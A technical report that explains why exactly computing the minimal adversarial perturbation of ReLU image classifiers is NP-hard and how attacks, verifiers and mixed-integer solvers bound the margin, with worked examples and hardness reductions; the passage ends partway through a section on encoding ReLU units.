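# Computing minimal adversarial perturbations: why the exact distance is intractable for deep networks and how attacks approximate it

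## What the minimal adversarial perturbation is

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. For an image classifier, it might be the smallest change to the pixels that turns "whale" into "turtle". Its size, called the input margin or just the margin, is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Researchers use the margin to measure robustness. If the margin is 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. For deep neural networks, no known algorithm computes the margin efficiently in general. In practice, researchers bound it from above with attacks, which are algorithms that search for small changes that alter the answer, and from below with proofs that no change up to a certain size alters it.

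Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first stated the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a label l other than its own, and looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They noted that r need not be unique, described computing it exactly as a hard problem, and approximated it instead. Later work has kept this basic formulation but varied its details.

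### The problem and its variants

A classifier with several classes computes one number per class for each input. These numbers, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, are the logits: the raw scores that a network outputs before a final step turns them into probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the answer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the problem for an input x with label y as

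minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ X,

where argmax picks out the highest-scoring class, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation δ in a chosen norm, and X is the set of valid inputs. For images X is usually the set of pixel vectors with all entries between 0 and 1.

In this definition y is the true label, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has margin zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead uses the classifier's own prediction on the unchanged input, so a misclassified input can also have a positive margin. The two definitions agree wherever the classifier is initially correct. A definition must also specify whether ties count. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) accepts a perturbation that only makes a rival class's score equal to that of the original class.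 If ties do not count, there is no smallest perturbation, only perturbations whose sizes come arbitrarily close to the margin. The margin is the same either way, except in degenerate cases where two scores touch without crossing.

The problem above is untargeted because its constraint accepts any wrong class, whereas Szegedy and colleagues solved a targeted problem, in which the wrong class is fixed in advance. The untargeted margin is the smallest of the targeted distances, so one can find it by solving for every target and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner (2016) do this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and call the result the best case for the attacker. They also report results for a random target and for the most difficult one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they try only 100 random targets per image to save time, so they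 may miss the nearest class and overestimate the best-case distance.

Definitions of the decision boundary also differ slightly. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines a boundary for each pair of classes, wherever their two logits are equal. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) counts only ties for the top score. This report uses the second definition, because a tie for third place doesn't affect the predicted class. Both definitions give the same margin. As one moves away from x, its original class keeps the top score until another class ties with it, so the first tie involving the original class is always for the top score.

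The choice of norm matters much more. The ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm, despite its name) counts the changed coordinates, ℓ1 sums the absolute changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Consider a greyscale image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a change of size 784 in ℓ0, 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a change of size 1 in all four. The first change is smaller than the second in ℓ∞ but larger in the other three, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

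Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that such norms approximate human perception of distance reasonably well, though they add that no metric measures perceived similarity perfectly. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) grants that ℓ2 perturbations may not be a realistic threat for images, but defends them as a basic, analysable case that reveals something about the geometry of classifiers. That seems a fair reason to study ℓ2 perturbations, but a weaker one for treating an ℓ2 margin as a measure of security.

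### The closed form for an affine classifier

There is one kind of classifier for which the problem is easy. Suppose there are two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, with the class given by the sign of f. (With two logits, f is their difference.) A perturbation δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality bounds the left-hand side:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

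The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p: ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. Every δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have size at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always attains this value, so the margin is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

In ℓ2, the smallest δ points straight at the boundary, parallel to w. In ℓ∞, it changes every coordinate with nonzero weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers |f|. For example, if w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 5, the ℓ2 margin is 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1 and the perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8). The ℓ∞ margin is 5/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.714, and the perturbation lowers both coordinates by that amount.

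The gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins widens in high dimensions. With 784 weights of size 0.01 and f(x) = 1, the ℓ2 margin is about 3.57 and the ℓ∞ margin is about 0.13, because hundreds of tiny changes all move the score in the same direction.

The division by the weights is essential because multiplying w and b by ten makes the score f(x) ten times larger without moving the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues call the margin measured in scores the output margin, and point out that one can compute it exactly even for a deep network. The input margin, which is the distance from the input to the boundary, becomes intractable.

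The formula also doesn't restrict the result to valid inputs. If the nearest point on the boundary has a pixel value of 1.2, outside the permitted range, we need the nearest point that is both on the plane and inside the box of permitted values. This is still easy to find for one plane. Croce and Hein cite a method for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that takes about as long as sorting the coordinates.

With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own plane, on which fₖ equals the score f_c of the current class c. The region in which the classifier answers c is then a convex polyhedron with these planes as its possible faces, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtain the margin as the distance to the nearest one:

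minimum over k ≠ c of |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖_q.

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the current class scores 5, two rivals score 4 and 2, and their weight vectors differ from the current class's by vectors of norm 0.5 and 3. The boundary with the runner-up is then (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2 away, while the boundary with the last-place class is only (5 − 2)/3 = 1 away.

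### A network with two hidden units

Deep networks are not affine, but many are piecewise affine. A ReLU unit computes max(0, a), where a is an affine function of the unit's inputs; the unit is on when a is positive and off otherwise. A network of these units computes a single affine function as long as no unit switches on or off. An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same units are on. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* that activation regions fit together face to face, like tiles, and that crossing from one to the next generally switches exactly one unit.

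Two units are enough to make the affine formula fail. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),

with the class given by the sign of f, and take the input (1, 0), where f = 1. Any point of the plane is a valid input. The lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5 cut the plane into four activation regions.

| Activation region | Units on | f in the region | Decision boundary in the region | ℓ2 distance from (1, 0) |
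|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0.5 (contains the input) | first | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ | x₁ = 3 | 2 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0.5 | both | 3.5 − 0.5x₁ − 4x₂ | 0.5x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.5 | 0.744 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0.5 | second | 3.5 − 4x₂ | x₂ = 0.875 | 1.329 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0.5 | none | 1.5 | none | none |

The margin is the smallest entry in the last column. In the region where both units are on, the affine expression has the value 3 at (1, 0) and weights of length √(0.5² + 4²) = √16.25, so its zero line is 3/√16.25 ≈ 0.744 away. The nearest point on that line is about (1.092, 0.738). This point lies in the region where the expression holds, which has to be checked for each line. For example, the line x₂ = 0.875 is 0.875 from the input at (1, 0.875), but the first unit is on there, so that part of the line is not on the boundary. The nearest point where the line is part of the boundary is (0, 0.875), at distance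 1.329.

The same procedure gives a margin of 3/4.5 ≈ 0.667 in ℓ∞, 3/4 = 0.75 in ℓ1, and 1 in ℓ0, since raising x₂ alone is enough. If valid inputs had to lie in the unit square, (1.092, 0.738) would be invalid, and the nearest valid boundary point would be (1, 0.75), at ℓ2 distance 0.75.

The affine formula can be applied at the input with the gradient of f in place of w. The gradient at (1, 0) is (−0.5, 0), because the second unit is off there and small changes in x₂ have no effect. The formula gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 and leads to the point (3, 0), which is more than two and a half times as far away as the true nearest point. It misses the nearest point because that part of the boundary lies where the second unit is on, and the gradient at the input doesn't include that unit's effect.

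Inspecting the point (3, 0) would not reveal the mistake either. According to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. The step from (1, 0) to (3, 0) has both properties. It also passes their further check that any shortened version of a minimal perturbation must leave the answer unchanged. These conditions can show that a perturbation is too long, but a perturbation that meets them all may still be far from minimal.

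At other inputs the formula underestimates the distance. At (4, 1) both units are on and f = −2.5, so the formula gives 2.5/√16.25 ≈ 0.620. A step of that length ends near (3.92, 0.38), where the second unit is off and f is still negative. The nearest boundary point is the corner (3, 0.5), at distance 1.118. The linearised distance alone therefore does not reliably bound the margin from above or below.

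With two units, one can list the regions by hand, but each additional unit can double the number of on/off patterns. Croce and Hein describe the general problem as non-convex and, for non-trivial classifiers, NP-hard.

### Bounds from above and from below

Any input that the network assigns to a different class gives an upper bound on the margin, but not a lower one. If such a point is at distance 2, the margin is at most 2, however the point was found, and running the network once is enough to check its class. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as a way to demonstrate an upper bound. A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that tries to make this bound as small as it can. If it fails or returns only distant points, the margin may be large, or the attack may be weak.

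A lower bound requires a proof because it covers infinitely many points, all those within some distance of the input. The two-unit network allows several proofs of different strength. The crudest uses the steepest slope anywhere. Since f never changes faster than √16.25 ≈ 4.03 per unit of distance, it cannot fall from 1 to zero within 1/4.03 ≈ 0.248. A better proof uses the region around the input, where f = 1.5 − 0.5x₁. The nearest edge of that region, the line x₂ = 0.5, is 0.5 away, and f stays positive within that distance, so the minimal perturbation is at least 0.5.

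GeoCert, an algorithm by Jordan and colleagues, extends the second argument from one region to the next. It keeps a list of the faces it has found, ordered by distance from the input, and always takes the nearest. If that face is a border between activation regions, its distance is a new certified lower bound on the margin, and the algorithm adds the faces of the region beyond it to the list. If the face belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the margin. From (1, 0), the list begins with the borders x₂ = 0.5 at distance 0.5 and x₁ = 0 at distance 1, and part of the decision boundary at distance 2. GeoCert takes the border at 0.5, enters the region where both units are on, and finds the decision boundary at 0.744. That is now the nearest face on the list, so the search ends without exploring the other two regions. On larger networks, GeoCert may have to explore exponentially many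 regions.

Much of the literature considers only whether some input within a given distance ε changes the network's answer. For the two-unit network, no such input exists at ε = 0.5, but one does at ε = 1. The result at ε = 1 would be the same whether the margin were 0.744 or 0.99. A fixed-budget attack searches for any misclassified input within ε, but if it finds none, one may still exist. A complete verifier, given enough time, either finds such an input or proves that there is none.

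Querying a complete verifier repeatedly yields the margin. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) track two distances: that of the closest adversarial input found so far, and the largest distance the verifier has proved safe, which starts at zero. They query the verifier at a distance between the two, update one of them according to the answer, and stop when the gap is below 0.001. Suppose a search with an ℓ2 verifier starts on the two-unit network from the known adversarial input at distance 2 and halves the interval each time. The verifier finds an adversarial input within distance 1, proves there is none within 0.5, finds one within 0.75, and proves there is none within 0.625. The margin is then between 0.625 and 0.75, and seven more queries bring the gap below 0.001.

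Each of these questions can take a lot of computation to answer. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, and reported that sound verification could then handle networks of a few hundred. When the verifier ran out of time, they had only the closest adversarial input found so far, whose distance is still a valid upper bound on the minimum.

### From margins to a robustness curve

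A robustness curve describes a classifier by combining the margins of many inputs. For every ε, it plots the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and whose margin exceeds ε. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of the usual accuracy at a single perturbation size.

Comparing classifiers at a single ε can mislead because their curves can cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers where one has lower error throughout the first set and the other has lower error throughout the second. Scionis and colleagues found that the rankings of real classifiers also change when ε moves away from the value that the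 public benchmark RobustBench uses. Under ℓ2, 17 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, shifted by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞.

Croce and Hein note that one run of their minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, and so an estimate of the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for every ε. But because each distance is an upper bound on the input's margin, the estimated curve lies on or above the true one.

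How far an attack's distance is above the true minimum depends on the attack. The two-unit network correctly classifies the four inputs (2.8, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as positive. Their ℓ2 margins are 0.2, 0.620, 0.744 and 0.875, so the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.9 is zero. An attack that took a single step by the affine formula would give distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 for the first three. It would find no perturbation for the fourth, because both units are off at (−1, 0) and the gradient is zero. It would therefore estimate robust accuracy at ε = 0.9 to be 75%.

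## Why exact computation is hard: a network that encodes a logical formula

Listing the activation regions by hand worked for two units, but 300 units can have as many as 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. A large number of cases doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The number of routes across a city also grows rapidly with the city's size, yet navigation software finds the shortest one in moments because it can rule out most routes without examining them. The evidence that computing the margin has no comparable shortcut is indirect. A fast algorithm for the margin would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm after decades of work.

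### NP-completeness and 3SAT

Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check.

3SAT is a standard example. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, such as (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃). Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A proposed assignment is easy to check, so 3SAT is in NP, but finding one that works may be hard, because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

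3SAT is also NP-complete, which means it is in NP and one can translate every other problem in NP into a 3SAT formula in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for 3SAT would therefore give us one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP, which most researchers doubt. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, meaning at least this hard, it is enough to find a reduction, which is a polynomial-time translation of 3SAT into the new problem.

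### A network whose maximum counts satisfied clauses

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that one can check by hand. The network has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable Xᵢ, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The literal Xᵢ has value xᵢ, and its negation has value 1 − xᵢ.

Each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them each take the value v of one literal and compute ReLU(v − ½), which is added to the score with weight 2/3. The fourth, the "overflow" unit, computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the clause's three literal values, and has weight −1. The network's score g is the sum of these weighted outputs over all clauses. For the single clause (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), the score is as follows.

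| Input | Literal units | L | Overflow unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ½, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 2/3 | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | ½ | 1/6 | −1/6 |

At any corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, a true clause adds 1/3 to g and a false clause adds 0. A clause with two or three true literals still adds only 1/3, because the overflow unit cancels the surplus. So g is a third of the number of satisfied clauses.

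The reduction would fail if some point between the corners scored higher than all of them. Soltanalian proves that this cannot happen. For a formula with m clauses,

maximum of g over the cube = (m − u) / 3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

His proof becomes quite short if one goes clause by clause. Let D be the sum, over the clause's three literals, of the distance from the literal's value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the four units of a clause together contribute

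min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

At the centre L = ½ and D = 3/2, which gives −1/6, as in the table. Rounding every input to 0 or 1, with ½ going up to 1, never lowers the score. If a clause is true after rounding, its contribution before rounding was at most 1/3, because D is never negative. If the clause is false after rounding, all three of its literal values went down to 0. Each value was equal to its distance from 0, so L = D/3 and the contribution before rounding was at most zero.

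Soltanalian also checked the identity on 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses. Each time, the maximum found by an exact solver matched the value given by the identity to within 10⁻¹⁴.

### From the maximum to the margin

Soltanalian's identity concerns the largest score in a cube. The step from that score to the margin, which is a distance, is derived from the identity and is not one of his theorems.

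The input is the centre of the cube, and the class depends on whether g exceeds the threshold (m − ½)/3. At the centre every clause contributes −1/6, so g = −m/6, which is below the threshold. The points within ℓ∞ distance ½ of the centre are exactly the points of the cube. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches m/3 at some corner, which is above the threshold, so the ℓ∞ margin is at most ½. If it isn't, g is at most (m − 1)/3 everywhere on the cube, which is below the threshold, so the margin is greater than ½. Any efficient way to compute the margin would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently.

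For example, a clause on three variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ can negate any subset of them, which gives eight possible clauses. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable. Its network has 32 units and a maximum of 7/3 ≈ 2.33 over the cube, below the threshold of 2.5. The nearest boundary point lies just outside the cube, and the margin is 19/36 ≈ 0.528. If a second copy of one of the other clauses replaces (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), setting every variable to false satisfies the formula. The maximum then rises to 8/3 ≈ 2.67, and the margin falls to 23/48 ≈ 0.479.

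This second margin follows from a general result that every satisfiable formula with m clauses has margin ½ − 1/(6m). Within ℓ∞ distance r ≤ ½ of the centre, every literal value is at least ½ − r away from both 0 and 1, so a clause contributes at most 1/3 − (½ − r). The total over m clauses can therefore reach the threshold only if r is at least ½ − 1/(6m). On the line from the centre to a satisfying corner, the score reaches the threshold at exactly this distance.

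All the literal units switch at the planes xᵢ = ½, which meet at the centre and cut the cube into 2ⁿ smaller cubes, one for each assignment. Within 1/6 of the centre, L is at least 1/3 for every clause, so each clause contributes 1/3 − D/3 whatever its literals are. The score therefore rises at the same rate towards all 2ⁿ corners. Because the score near the input doesn't distinguish satisfying assignments from the others, an attack that uses only gradients there has no basis for choosing a direction.

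The argument works for every norm if inputs must lie in the cube, as pixel values do. The network then has an adversarial perturbation if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise has none of any size.

Deciding whether the ℓ∞ margin is at most ε is also in NP. When the answer is yes, the on/off pattern of the units at an adversarial input within ε is a short proof. The network is affine on the region of inputs that share this pattern, so linear programming can efficiently check whether the region contains an adversarial input within ε.

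### What the published theorems cover

The best-known hardness result comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. They claim that, for a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether any input satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. Their proof also starts from 3SAT. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the three literal values. If every input is 0 or 1, the result is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. The output constraint requires these results to add up to the number of clauses.

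However, linear constraints cannot force real-valued inputs to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore add units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x and a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intend this to keep x within ε of 0 or 1, but it also allows x = ½, where the expression is zero. If every input is ½, every clause evaluates to 1 − max(0, 1 − 3/2) = 1, so the construction as printed accepts every formula, satisfiable or not.

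The claim is sound, but Sälzer and Lange note flaws in its proof and repair its treatment of real-valued inputs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and its extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also supply a missing step in the argument that the problem is in NP. A satisfying input counts as a short proof only if it can be written in few digits, and Katz and colleagues had not bounded its length. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple constraints.

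Hardness for arbitrary linear constraints doesn't settle the question for adversarial perturbations, since a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, treat this case directly. Given a ReLU classifier, an input x and a distance ε, they prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within ε of x gets a different class. The theorem covers every ℓp norm with p above 0, including ℓ∞, and both targeted and untargeted attacks. (It leaves out ℓ0, which the argument from the cube covers if inputs outside the cube are invalid.)

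The theorem assumes that inputs have fixed precision, meaning they all use the same number of bits and any two different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Most image formats and ordinary floating-point numbers meet this condition, but the set of all rational numbers in an interval does not.

Marro and Lombardi point out that proving that no adversarial input exists within ε is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. Here, a single adversarial input is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness. For those networks, even writing down a proof of the exact margin would take too long.

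Marro and Lombardi's main theorem is that training a ReLU network for robustness, by finding parameters that make it robust at even a single input, is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and that researchers believe is strictly harder. The problem is this hard because the same parameters must withstand every perturbation.

### Approximating the margin is hard too

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ℓ1 margin is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of hidden nodes and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For many other NP-hard problems, a nearly optimal solution is much easier to find than an optimal one.

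They start from the set-cover problem. Given some elements and d sets of them, one has to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. The network has one input uⱼ per set, all starting at zero, and first computes

tⱼ = −max(0, 1/d − uⱼ) + max(0, uⱼ − 1 + 1/d).

The value tⱼ is negative when uⱼ is below 1/d, positive when uⱼ is above 1 − 1/d, and zero in between. For each element, the network takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain it, and the score is the smallest of these values. (ReLU units can compute a maximum because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).) The score is positive only if every element belongs to some set whose input is above 1 − 1/d. When the score is positive, the sets whose inputs are near 1 therefore cover every element, and the ℓ1 distance from the origin is roughly the number of these sets.

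Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No single set covers all three elements, but any two do. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation that makes the score positive raises two inputs just past 2/3, so the margin is 4/3. In general, the margin is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover, so a good approximation to one gives a good approximation to the other. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm approximates set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for n elements, unless P = NP.

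The score is exactly zero over a large region much closer to the origin, so the margin here has to mean the distance to a positive score, not to a tie. Also, n is the number of elements in the set-cover problem but the number of hidden nodes in the theorem, and the network has more nodes than there are elements. As long as the number of sets is polynomial in the number of elements, this difference can shrink the constant in front of ln n, but the factor still grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

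The result applies equally to attacks, which give upper bounds on the margin, and to proofs, which give lower bounds. If an algorithm guaranteed a lower bound within a factor α of the margin, multiplying that bound by α would give an upper bound within the same factor. Similarly, dividing an upper bound with this guarantee by α would give a lower bound within the same factor.

The set-cover network also resembles a real image classifier in that an input of the other class is easy to find. For an image classifier, a photograph of something else will usually do. In the set-cover network, the all-ones input always belongs to the other class, and the hard part is finding a close one. In the 3SAT network, it is hard even to tell whether the cube contains any input of the other class.

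### Networks with few inputs

These reductions need many inputs, one for every variable or every set. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the number of inputs, d, is small.

Froese and colleagues begin with an algorithm that lists all the activation regions. In the first hidden layer, each of up to n units switches on or off across a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer's units are affine, so that layer's hyperplanes cut the piece into at most about nᵈ smaller ones. The paper counts the output as a layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For the two-unit network, with n = 2, ℓ = 2 and d = 2, the formula gives 2² = 4, which happens to be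 exact.

The algorithm then solves a linear program in each region. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, so it is polynomial when the number of layers and the number of inputs are both fixed. The same enumeration gives the ℓ∞ margin, because finding the nearest adversarial point within one region is also a linear program.

For one hidden layer of 300 units and five inputs, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 300⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹² linear programs, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the formula gives a number larger than 2³⁰⁰, so it does not improve on that count.

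The basic lower bound of Froese and colleagues concerns positivity, the question of whether a network's output is above zero anywhere. For any fixed number of layers from two up, the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d, so listing the regions is essentially optimal. The bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

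The proof for two-layer networks uses a graph whose nodes have k colours. The task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. Each node's code is a whole number from a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. Narrow spikes raise the output when an input is close to a node's code, and when the sum of two inputs is close to that of two joined nodes. The output reaches its highest possible value, k + k(k − 1)/2, only if the graph contains the k nodes; otherwise it stays at least 1 lower. The network needs only k inputs, whereas the 3SAT reduction needs one for every variable.

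These lower bounds apply to positivity and to verification in general. Froese and colleagues do not state them for the distance from a given input to the decision boundary, so a lower bound for that distance would need its own proof. They also show that positivity is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

### Noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, and they may be hard only because those weights have exact values. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise perturbs its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

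Soltanalian applies it to exact verification. He takes networks whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to each weight and bias, then clips and rounds the results. He concludes that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed in this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

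The proof needs a wider gap between the two kinds of formula. With the threshold (m − ½)/3, the maximum can be as close as 1/6 to the threshold, however many clauses there are, and noise in thousands of weights could easily change it by more than that. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from the maximum in either case. His bound on the effect of the noise averages about 0.009m. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). Since the cube is the set of points within ℓ∞ distance ½ of its centre, the result also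 applies to deciding whether the centre's margin exceeds ½.

He tested the effect of the growing gap in simulations that joined up to 128 copies of an eight-clause block, and recorded the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when the gap grew with the network, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the gap stayed fixed.

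Soltanalian is the sole author of this technical report and acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. This hardly matters for the identity about the maximum, because readers can check it in a few lines. The noise theorem takes many more steps to prove, so it deserves some caution until other specialists have examined it.

### Worst cases and trained networks

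All of these theorems are worst-case results. They show that, under the stated assumptions, no efficient algorithm handles every network, but not that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Soltanalian's noise theorem has the same limit, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added.

Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are in practice. They still expect the theorems to matter there, because neural networks can learn functions as complicated as Boolean formulas and because robustness is a claim about every nearby input. But a network's ability to represent a hard formula doesn't mean that training on images will produce one. The 3SAT network is also hard because of an unusual feature. Every literal unit is exactly at its switching point at the chosen input, so even the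 smallest neighbourhood of that input meets 2ⁿ regions. There is no obvious reason why a photograph should sit at such a point in a trained network.

The amount of computation depends heavily on how many units can switch on or off near the input. If simple bounds show that all but k units stay on or stay off throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, then solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs is enough to determine whether the ball contains an adversarial input. For k = 10, that is 1,024 programs, even if the network has thousands of units. A small ε tends to keep k small, whereas the 3SAT reduction needs a radius of ½, which is half the range of every input.

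Some restricted classes of classifier have polynomial-time algorithms for every instance. Affine classifiers have the closed form, and ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and inputs have the enumeration algorithm. If a two-class network's score never decreases when any input increases, the lowest and highest scores in an ℓ∞ ball are at two known corners, so bisection on ε approximates the margin to any precision. Marro and Lombardi cite two further cases from earlier work. Classifiers trained on product distributions, in which the input features are independent, have exact polynomial-time attacks. For classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial, a polynomial-time algorithm either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example.

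An ordinary image classifier belongs to none of these classes, so an exact solver for it has no useful guarantee on its running time, though it may still finish. Katz and colleagues compare this to 3SAT solvers, which often perform reasonably well despite the exponential worst case. In their experiments on networks with 300 ReLU units, the solver could ignore or discard many units during the search, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

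## Computing the exact distance with a mixed-integer solver

If we knew which units were on at the nearest adversarial input, linear programming would find that input quickly. A mixed-integer linear program lets a solver choose the units' states and the input together. Such a program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Solving one is NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers finish many of them in reasonable time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes MIPVerify, a verifier that translates a network and an input into such a program and passes it to the solver Gurobi.

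### Encoding a ReLU unit

Let z be a unit's input and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. A binary variable a is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The equation y = max(0, z) is then equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y to be zero, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The constraint y ≤ z − l has no effect, because z is never below l. When a = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0.

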